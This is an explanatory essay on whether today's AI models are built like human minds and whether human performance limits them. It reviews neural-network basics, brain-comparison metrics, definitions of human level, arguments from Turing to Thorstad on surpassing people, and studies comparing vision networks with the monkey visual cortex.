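# Whether today's AI is built like human intelligence, and whether human performance is its limit

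## What the two questions mean

Large AI models are computer programs that learn their abilities from examples, whereas older software followed rules that programmers wrote. The best known are the language models behind chat assistants. People disagree about two questions. The first is whether these models are organised, learn and compute like human minds and brains. The second is whether human performance is a limit that machines are unlikely to pass.

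An answer to one question does not settle the other. A machine that worked just as a person does might stop at a person's level, or it might go past it, since a program runs faster on a faster computer and its owner can copy it, memories included, as often as the hardware allows. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists speed and copying among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. A machine that worked quite differently could also stop short of human performance or go past it. Aircraft and birds are the usual comparison. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) points out that an airliner carries hundreds of people over the Pacific, which no bird can do, yet until drones arrived no aircraft could do the carrier pigeon's job of delivering one small parcel.

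The two questions do overlap in places. Learning only by copying people, for example, is a fact about how a model learns, and it may also be a reason to expect the model not to exceed human performance.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function:

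y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The function f can be as simple as keeping the total if it is positive and outputting zero otherwise. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. The network's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that stands for that input inside the network. Neuroscientists use the same word for a pattern of activity in a brain.

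A training program sets the weights automatically. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. This backward pass is called backpropagation. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and goes on to the next example.

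A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to make it useful. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and converts each token into a long list of numbers. "Attention" layers then mix information from earlier tokens into each list. The list for "bat" may begin with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal if "baseball" came earlier. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. In training, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

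This first stage is imitation learning, because the target is always text that a person wrote. Developers then train the model on examples of instructions followed well and on human raters' preferences between outputs. "Reasoning" models go through a further stage, in which they learn to produce a long run of intermediate tokens before answering. This stage commonly uses reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of providing examples to copy. The difference matters to whether human performance is the limit, because rewards, unlike examples, need not reflect a person's level of skill.

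### Artificial units and biological neurons

The word "neural" goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes their proposal as an accidental foundation of artificial intelligence. Biologists' picture of the neuron has since become far more complicated, while the artificial unit has mostly stayed simple.

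A neuron sends spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, whereas an artificial unit outputs a number. The neuron receives its inputs on dendrites, a branching tree that biologists long thought only carried signals passively. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) reviews the evidence that the branches also compute. One kind of local spike occurs only when a chemical signal reaches a stretch of dendrite that is already electrically excited enough, which makes it roughly an AND operation. A single branch of a human cortical dendrite can also compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. One standard artificial unit cannot compute this, so an artificial network needs an extra layer to do it.

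Some researchers have asked how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that it needed at least two layers, as *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts. Beniaguev and colleagues used seven layers and 9.2 million adjustable weights in 2021, though according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* four layers did nearly as well. The answers differ partly because the earlier network had to match average firing rates, while the later one had to match the timing of firing to the millisecond. So the number of artificial units equivalent to one neuron isn't fixed, but it is clearly more than one.

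Brains also have many more kinds of parts than most artificial networks, which repeat a few kinds of unit. The conference report *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)* describes a census that sorted more than 3.3 million cells from three adult human brains into 31 broad categories, each with finer types. Most artificial networks also keep their wiring fixed while the weights change, whereas in a living brain the contact points on dendrites grow and disappear with experience. Hu and colleagues add that backpropagation looks implausible as a description of the brain because it would need matching return pathways to carry the error back from layer to layer.

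People get the energy comparison wrong more often than any other. Hu and colleagues contrast the brain's 20 watts with the megawatts that leading AI models consume. Both figures are fair, but the comparison is between one person and machinery that serves a great many users at once. Olin-Ammentorp instead compares energy per word. A person who talks at 200 words a minute on 20 watts uses about 6 joules a word, and the twelve language models in a public benchmark generally used less than that on commodity data-centre chips. This was possible only with batching, which means handling many requests together so that each fetch of the weights from memory serves all of them. The brain does not use batching, and the 0.1 to 1 quadrillion synapses that connect its 86 billion neurons hold far more information than any one AI chip.

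Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years. At 100 watts, that is about 22 million watt-hours. The largest training runs in the same comparison use billions of watt-hours.

### What resemblance could mean

The differences in cells and energy are differences of material, and whether they matter depends on the kind of resemblance in question. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it uses. The implementation level covers the physical material that carries out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues,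 2025) applies all three to people and to language models.

Suppose two sealed boxes add whole numbers. The carrying box adds column by column from right to left, carrying digits where necessary, as children learn at school. The counting box starts at the first number and counts up by ones. Given 38 + 47, both print 85. They are alike at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, and we can detect the difference without opening them. The counting box takes a thousand times longer to add 38 + 47,000 than 38 + 47, while the carrying box has only three more columns to process. If the carrying box makes a mistake, its answer will tend to be off by ten, while the counting box's will tend to be off by one. Psychologists use people's reaction times and error patterns in the same way, and Ku and colleagues recommend studying language models' errors for the same purpose.

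The carrying box could be built from brass gears or from transistors and follow the same procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a similar example of one algorithm that can run as Python code on a laptop, as C++ on another machine, or by hand, with a person sorting index cards. It also argues that Marr's bottom level lumps together three separate matters: the physical cause-and-effect structure of a device, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's exchange with its surroundings. Someone who objects that a language model "is not built like a brain" could mean any of the three.

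Keller and Eisenmann observe that language models keep showing capabilities nobody could predict from what engineers specified at each level, namely the training objective, the software that multiplies the matrices, and the chips. The matrix multiplications allow many different procedures, just as the rules of transistors allow both the carrying box and the counting box. Training builds the procedure a model uses, and no one wrote it down, so finding it takes experiments.

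Marr's levels leave out two things. One is organisation, meaning how a system divides up its work. When different parts do different kinds of work, this is called functional specialisation. For example, a single adding box might contain one mechanism for small sums and another for large ones. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) applies the same idea to language models. One big model could contain two networks for two tasks, with a switch that sends each input to the right one. So the fact that a single model handles many tasks is not evidence that it handles them all in the same way.

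The other addition is learning, meaning how the system acquired its procedure. A factory can set a box to add, or the box can learn addition from examples. Chemla and Nefdt argue that both training and selection among models shape a language model. In this selection, developers compare many designs on standard tests and build on the best ones, much as natural selection works on a species. Comparing a model's training with a child's upbringing leaves out this selection for the model and evolution for the child.

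### Comparing a network with a brain recording

Much of the evidence about resemblance concerns representations, and the standard tool is the encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from a network's representation of the same stimulus. In a typical study, people listen to a story in a scanner. The researchers feed the same story to a language model and record the activity of its units. Using perhaps 80% of the data, they fit the regression to predict the signal in each small block of brain tissue from the units' activity. They then predict the signal for the remaining 20% and correlate the prediction with the recording. The brain score measures how well the encoding model predicts this held-out part.

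Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The noise ceiling is the best score obtainable given that noise. It is a property of the data and has no bearing on any limit to intelligence. If an encoding model reaches a raw correlation of 0.3 and the noise ceiling is 0.5, its normalised score is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Real ceilings can be lower. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) divides by 0.32, so a raw correlation of 0.16 would give a normalised score of 0.5.

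Researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the recordings themselves. In *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a model of brain responses to films, participants watched two of the films twice. If ρ is the correlation between the two viewings, the ceiling is √(2ρ / (1 + ρ)), so a ρ of 0.143 gives the ceiling of 0.5 in the invented example. This method is harder to use with stories, because listeners already know the story the second time. *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* therefore estimates the ceiling from how well each listener's recording matches the average over all listeners.

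Normalised scores are easy to misread as shares of variance, but they are ratios of correlations and have to be squared first. In the example, the encoding model accounts for 9% of the variation in the recording (0.3²), and the most any model could account for is 25% (0.5²). The model therefore accounts for 36% of the explainable variance, not 60%. *TRIBE* reports an average normalised correlation of 0.54 and equates it with 54% of the explainable variance, but about 30% would be closer.

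In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) point out a worse error, which van Bree and colleagues had documented the year before. Some researchers mistake the reliability of the data, here the 0.25 under the square root, for the highest possible correlation. They would divide 0.3 by 0.25 and get a score of 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1. Through mathematical analysis checked by simulations, Maier and colleagues also found that the common methods of estimating the ceiling set it too low in some situations, which inflates the model's score. If the true ceiling in the example were 0.6 rather than 0.5, the score would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

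Even a valid score near 1 doesn't show whether the network and the brain use the same procedure. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained to transcribe speech accounted for essentially all the explainable variance at some recording sites in the auditory cortex of squirrel monkeys, which do not transcribe speech. Similarly, both adding boxes hold the answer somewhere inside when they finish, so a regression could predict the final state of one from the final state of the other even though they took different steps to get there.

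### What counts as human level

"Human level" can mean the level of a typical person, an expert, the best person ever to do the task, or humanity working together with its tools. A chess program that beats most casual players but loses to every master is above human level if the standard is a typical person and below it if the standard is an expert.

The human baseline, the score against which researchers compare a machine, depends on which people they test and how. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. Their tests are designed to measure only what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine could match people on every test without resembling them at any deeper level.

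Morris and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* by comparing systems with skilled adults. A system is "competent" at the 50th percentile of that group, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces this scheme. The choice of baseline makes a large difference for any skill that most people lack. Most adults don't write code, so a program that writes a little outperforms the median adult but may still be far below the median programmer.

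Strictly speaking, "superhuman" means better than the best person at a stated task. That is hard to establish by testing a sample of people because, as Burnell and colleagues concede, even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

Humanity with its tools is the hardest standard to define because people do better work as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could match any machine by first building an equally good one and then using it. To rule this out, they require a "superintelligence" to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Their "human-level" AI only has to match the median individual on most cognitive tasks, so a system can reach that level and still be far from superintelligence.

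### Four kinds of limit

A limit in principle is a bound that no machine of any design could pass. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running (the halting problem). Genewein and colleagues list other limits, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. None of these limits is specific to human-level intelligence, and the physical ones apply to brains too. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. They also warn that such limits seldom show whether a concrete feat, such as "curing" ageing, is possible.

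Training data limits a system that learns only from human examples. A network that learns chess purely by imitating beginners, and imitates them perfectly, will play like a beginner. This limit belongs to the training method, so a program that instead learns by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning does not face it. Genewein and colleagues likewise look to simulations and interactive environments as sources of data beyond what people have written.

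The task itself can also limit performance, either because a perfect score can't be beaten or because nobody can predict the outcome. In the long run, no one can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time, so a machine that only matches people at this is not limited by its intelligence.

Finally, a limit of the scale arises when a scoring rule gives no credit beyond the human level. Burnell and colleagues score a system by the percentage of people in the sample that it outperforms, which cannot exceed 100. A system slightly better than the best person in the sample would get the same score as one that is vastly better, and a graph of these scores over the years would flatten at the top of the human range even if the systems kept improving.

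## Arguments about a limit at the human level, 1950 to 2024

People spent decades arguing over whether machines could surpass the human level before any machine came near it outside a few narrow tasks. With no such machine to test, they reasoned from logic, physics, evolution and economic history. Some concluded that machines cannot surpass people, others only that machines will not improve explosively, and a good argument for one claim may be irrelevant to the other.

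### Turing's universal machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing described a property of digital computers that he called universality. If a machine moves between a finite number of distinct states, a table can describe it completely by listing the next state and the output for each state and input. A computer that stores this table can look up what the machine would do and produce the same output. One computer can therefore imitate every machine of this kind, given a new program for each and enough storage and speed.

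A year later, in the BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he applied this to brains:

1. A digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can imitate any machine whose behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation.
2. A brain is such a machine.
3. So a digital computer with the right program can behave like a brain.

Turing himself pointed out some weaknesses in his argument. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy makes it impossible to predict a brain's behaviour, even in theory. Brains also vary continuously, whereas digital computers jump between states. Turing thought this difference didn't matter, because an imitation only has to give the right sort of answer. A digital computer imitating an analogue one that calculates π could choose at random among values from 3.12 to 3.16, and an interrogator would struggle to tell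 the two machines apart. There were also practical problems, since nobody knew how to write the program and existing computers had too little storage. The Manchester computer held about 165,000 binary digits, and Turing thought that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large.

If the argument works, a machine can reach the human level in principle, but it doesn't follow that any machine would go further. Turing expected that one would. In the talk he warned that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do. In another lecture of 1951, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities. He had some reason for confidence, since the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. The cyberneticist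 W. Ross Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, compared thinking machines to engines, which had long supplied far more power than human muscles.

### Gödel's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any formal system S that can do basic arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "S cannot prove this sentence". If S is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true.

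J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. He argued that every machine is a formal system in physical form. For any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is therefore a sentence G that the machine cannot produce as true but that people can see is true. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if Lucas was right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person, even in principle.

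Turing had answered a version of this argument in 1950. He wrote that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of the limits that apply to machines, and that people give wrong answers too often to feel superior when a machine does. He added that a person who outdoes one machine has not outdone all of them.

The usual reply today is that people can prove only that if S is consistent, then G is true, and S can generally prove that as well. To assert G outright, a person has to know that S is consistent, which could be impossible to establish for a system as complicated as a mathematician. Nor has anyone shown that people are consistent. Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic seemed sound to him until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas in the same journal, called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".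 Everyone except Lucas can assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradiction, but it hardly follows that everyone else has a more powerful mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He applied it to the methods that mathematicians collectively accept, assumed they were sound, and inferred that human insight depends on some physical process that no computer can simulate. Nobody has found such a process. The reply about consistency applies here too, because mathematicians might be following a sound algorithm without being able to know it is sound.

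### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could therefore design a machine better than itself. Good also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a good guess now. But he expected it too soon, putting the odds of one being built within the twentieth century at better than even, according to a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

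Good's argument assumes a machine already above the human level, so it gives no reason to think that anyone will build one. It also doesn't establish how large the later improvements would be. If the machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the next is 5% better than that, and the gains keep halving, every machine is better than the last but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

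### Whether anything marks out the human level

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2008 that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He reasoned that all people have nearly the same brain design, because a species that reproduces sexually cannot maintain complex machinery that only some of its members have. Einstein and a village idiot are therefore close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. Machine progress depends on factors such as cheaper chips and better algorithms, which have nothing to do with where people are on the scale, so it would be a strange coincidence if progress stopped within that narrow range.

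But this scale has no unit. Chess has one, the Elo rating, where each 400-point gap multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten. A world champion rated 2,800 would therefore have expected odds of 10,000 to 1 against a weak club player rated 1,200. The human range may be narrow if we compare brain designs but very wide if we compare results.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers added a step missing from Good's argument. He called a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because repeating it doesn't give parents a more intelligent child, and copying a particular brain into software might not be either. Machine learning usually is, because developers can enlarge the network or train it for longer. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, extending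 it should produce AI above the human level before long, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Imitation learning may be an exception, because more of it may only produce a closer imitation of people.

### Universal explainers and faster hardware

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch drew nearly the opposite lesson from universality. A universal computer can run any computation, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that people's ability to create explanations is also universal, so no other kind of mind could grasp a class of explanations that people could not. In his view, a machine might think faster or remember more, but people could close such gaps with tools.

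This may be true and make little practical difference, because two systems that are equal in principle can differ in performance by any amount. A language model with 10 billion weights does roughly 20 billion multiplications and additions for every token it produces. A person could do the same calculations on paper, but at one per second, each token would take more than 600 years.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave figures for the gap between brains and computer hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a microprocessor then ran at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, but light in an optical cable can approach 300 million. In the time a nerve signal takes to cross 15 centimetres of brain, light in a vacuum travels 375 kilometres, so a machine could be far larger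 than a brain and its parts could still communicate as quickly. Human working memory holds only four or five chunks of information at a time, while a computer's can be expanded by adding hardware.

The ability to copy a trained model may matter more than any of these. A person needs about two decades of upbringing and education, and the next person has to start again. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at two bytes per weight, is a 20-gigabyte file, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection transfers in 16 seconds.

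Comparing clock speeds greatly exaggerates the difference in speed of thought, because it takes many artificial units to match one neuron, and a model needs a huge number of operations for each word. A person speaks about three words a second, while chat services commonly produce tens or hundreds of tokens a second. This advantage is large but far smaller than the ten-million-fold difference in clock speed.

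Bostrom also argued that people are probably near the minimum intelligence that a technological civilisation requires, because our ancestors built one almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were clever enough to do so. There is no particular reason to think people are near the maximum. Even if evolution has gone about as far as it could in enlarging the brain, it was working under biological constraints that machines don't have, though machines do have limits of their own. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* lists several of the biological constraints: the energy and heat of a bigger brain, the width of the birth canal, the slowness of long nerve fibres, and the random misfiring that sets in when neurons get much smaller.

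### Kelly on the many dimensions of intelligence

Kevin Kelly argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence does not lie on a single scale, because it consists of many kinds of thinking that different minds combine differently. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could. Kelly also argued that engineers cannot maximise every quality of a design at once, so a mind that does everything will be outperformed by specialists. He concluded that machines would surpass people in many dimensions, as calculators already did, but that no one machine would do everything better.

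Kelly went further in one passage and asked why people might not already be at the maximum. He argued that temperature, space, time and speed are all finite, so reason is presumably finite too. Even if it is, its limit could be far above the human level. Speed is limited by the speed of light, for example, yet jet aircraft fly much faster than any bird. Kelly gave no evidence that the limit of intelligence is near the human level.

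The point about dimensions is stronger. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that a capable system may fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that a high score on one kind of test doesn't establish ability elsewhere. Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) maintains, however, that arguments about the growth of intelligence can make sense even if the concept is as fuzzy as any other. On trade-offs, *There are no free lunches* points out that people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, which is odd if each ability comes at the expense of the rest. An artificial system could also switch its modules on and off to suit the task more freely than a person can.

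Kelly also objected to Turing, arguing that universality does not account for time. Two computers made of different materials will not run the same process at the same speed, and Kelly inferred that thinking very like a human's requires tissue very like a human's. Even if he is right, this limits how closely AI can resemble human thinking, not how well it can perform. Kelly considered AI's difference from human thinking to be its main asset.

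### Chollet on environment and culture

Later that year the software engineer François Chollet published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In passages reproduced in Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely*, he argues that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than its own, and that people achieve what they do through civilisation and its tools. He argues that extra brainpower alone adds little past a certain point, and saw no evidence that someone with an IQ of 170 is more likely to have a great impact in their field than someone with an IQ of 130. In his view, a machine would depend on its surroundings in the same way, so it could not rapidly become more intelligent by redesigning itself. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence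 from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with technology and other means.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited feral children, who grow up without human culture and never develop normal human abilities. Yudkowsky compared this with the visual cortex, which develops poorly without light. Light and other people were both reliably present as humans evolved, he argued, so there was no selection for a brain that could develop without them, but an engineer might design one. He added that humanity as a whole had no outside teacher, so the culture Chollet describes must have developed from nothing. In response to Chollet's point about the lone brain, he argued that no single person has built an airliner either, and that nothing stops AI systems from working in groups.

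Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats random guessing across all possible problems. For example, if all eight sequences of three coin flips are equally likely, heads and tails are equally common after any first two flips, so every rule for predicting the third is right half the time.

The theorem counts every possible sequence equally, including the great majority that have no pattern. The world we live in does have patterns, and there some methods are more general than others. Yudkowsky's example is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability of heads after M heads and N tails as:

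(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 1/2 before any flips, and at 151/227, or about 0.67, after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always answers 0.73 is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. After a couple of hundred flips, Laplace's rule does almost as well on that coin, and it also works on coins with any other bias. A person is more general still. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, the person predicts every flip, while Laplace's rule settles on 1/3. The theorem doesn't show that people are the most general predictors possible.

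Chollet has since come closer to claiming a limit at the human level. In a post quoted in Alex Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet describes intelligence as the ratio at which experience is converted into usable knowledge, and says this ratio has an upper bound. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which at some point hardly matters. Towell takes him to mean that people are already close to the bound. Chollet leaves speed and memory out of the ratio, arguing that people can get most of their benefits from tools. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still consider only about seven of them together and would miss any pattern that involves hundreds at once. His example is protein folding, which the program AlphaFold solved after decades of human effort.

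### Cannell on energy

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know* (2022) that the brain is near the physical limits of energy efficiency for a computer of its kind. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the brain's 0.1 to 1 quadrillion synapses passes on one signal a second, a brain running on 20 watts uses about 7 million to 70 million times that much per signal. Cannell argued that this gap doesn't show the brain is inefficient, because the minimum applies to a single, unreliable bit, whereas a synapse performs something more like a multiplication, and because most of the energy in any computer of this sort is used to move signals along its wiring.

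Physicists and engineers have disputed the details, but even if Cannell is right, the limit applies only to computation per joule. Total computation can still grow with the power supply, and a 100-megawatt data centre draws as much power as five million brains. Cannell was arguing against the idea that a machine could redesign its hardware and quickly become millions of times more efficient. He did not claim that machines must stop at the human level.

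### Thorstad on diminishing returns

David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. He doubts what is supposed to happen next, which is growth so fast and so prolonged that machines end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Bostrom had modelled it like this:

rate of intelligence change = optimisation power / recalcitrance

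Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the effort each further unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposed that optimisation power rises with the system's intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Under these assumptions, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

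Thorstad's figures fit a version in which the system starts at I = 1, outside researchers contribute one unit of effort throughout, and the system contributes I units. Keeping the same starting pace and changing only the recalcitrance gives very different results:

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
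| Rises in proportion to I | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The choice matters a great deal for a thousandfold increase but little for a doubling. Thorstad similarly concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge.

Thorstad has good evidence that recalcitrance usually rises. The number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chip capacity kept doubling about every two years only because money and staff increased vastly. Bostrom had cited this doubling, known as Moore's law, as a case of steady progress from roughly constant effort. Thorstad adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation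 becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole computation runs only ten times faster.

Chalmers assumed that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent designs, and cited the gap between Turing's inventions and an average person's as support. Thorstad objects that this is one data point, from a time when the easy discoveries in computing had not yet been made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

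Moore's law can also support the other side, since chips kept improving for over forty years even as research on them got harder. Copies of an AI researcher would be a new source of research effort, and some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. Thorstad also cites findings that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, but these findings can be read another way. Each 400 points of rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in rating are exponential gains in odds.

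### What each argument would establish

If we grant each argument its premises, the conclusions fall into these groups:

| Conclusion | Who argues for it | Where it would leave machines |
|---|---|---|
| A computer can do whatever a brain does | Turing | At the human level, with no view on what lies beyond |
| Nothing stops progress at the human level | Good, Yudkowsky, Chalmers, Bostrom | Above people |
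| No machine can match the mind | Lucas, Penrose | Below people at recognising certain mathematical truths |
| No machine will be better at everything | Kelly | Above people in some abilities and below them in others |
| Improvement will not be explosive | Chollet in 2017, Thorstad | At any level, but slowly |
| Hardware cannot become vastly more efficient | Cannell | At any level, for enough electricity |
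| People can understand anything that any mind can | Deutsch | Faster than people, with the same reach |
| People learn from experience almost as efficiently as possible | Chollet's later post, on Towell's reading | Near people in this one ability |

Only the last two rows describe a limit at or near the human level, and neither limit applies to speed or memory. Kelly raised the possibility of a general maximum at that level but did not argue that it exists. The more specific proposals are more likely to be right. For instance, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect machines to do little better than people at particular tasks such as forecasting, where much of the outcome may be impossible to predict.

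## Image-recognition networks compared with the visual cortex, 2012 to 2026

In the early 2010s, researchers began to test experimentally whether AI systems work like brains, starting with vision. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in a contest to name the objects in photographs. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, and accuracy on ImageNet became the usual measure of progress in image recognition.

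Neuroscientists already knew the outline of how monkeys recognise objects. Signals from the eye pass through a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. Neurons in V1, near the start of the chain, respond to edges. V4 is midway, and the chain ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the firing of a population of neurons distinguishes a car from a face, whatever the object's size or angle. People have a similar pathway. But neuroscientists lacked a model that could predict how a given neuron in V4 or IT would respond to a new picture.

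### Networks that predicted neurons

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues found such a model by searching for networks that were good at recognition. They used 5,760 images of computer-rendered objects in eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and the random backgrounds gave no clue to what they were. Two macaques saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4.

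The researchers then generated almost 6,000 small convolutional networks, which apply the same computation at every place in an image. They chose some designs at random, optimised others for object recognition, and optimised the rest for predicting the responses of IT neurons. In every group, the networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among the random designs and 0.78 among those optimised for recognition. The best networks optimised for recognition predicted IT responses as well as the best ones optimised using the neural data.

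The researchers then optimised a larger, four-layer network for recognition on a separate set of images, which contained none of the same objects. It matched people on the recognition tasks. An encoding model based on its top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. One based on the layer below accounted for 51.7% in V4. These figures come from squared correlations, so they are shares of variance.

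Yamins and colleagues had fitted the network to brain data only in the final regression. They inferred that evolution and development had selected the visual cortex for recognition, and that the same pressure on a layered network leads to similar representations. Any two systems that produce the right answer will have something in common, as the two adding boxes did, so the researchers also tested a hypothetical model that was given the category of every image. It predicted IT much less well than the network did, and V4 hardly at all. The network therefore matched the brain at an intermediate stage as well as in its answers. It still left about half of the explainable variance unexplained.

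### Early signs of difference

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Making such an "adversarial" image uses the same calculation as training, but changes the pixels to increase the error instead of changing the weights to reduce it. In the best-known example, a network that had correctly labelled a picture of a panda labelled the altered version a gibbon with 99% confidence.

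Neurons in the brain are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to disrupt the response to it. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* describes attacks computed directly against monkeys' brain activity. The neurons were about as susceptible as the units of networks trained to resist such attacks. The stability of human perception may therefore depend on how the brain combines many neurons' signals. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) found that resistant networks also resemble brains more closely than standard networks do in predicting which small changes to an image alter the brain's response.

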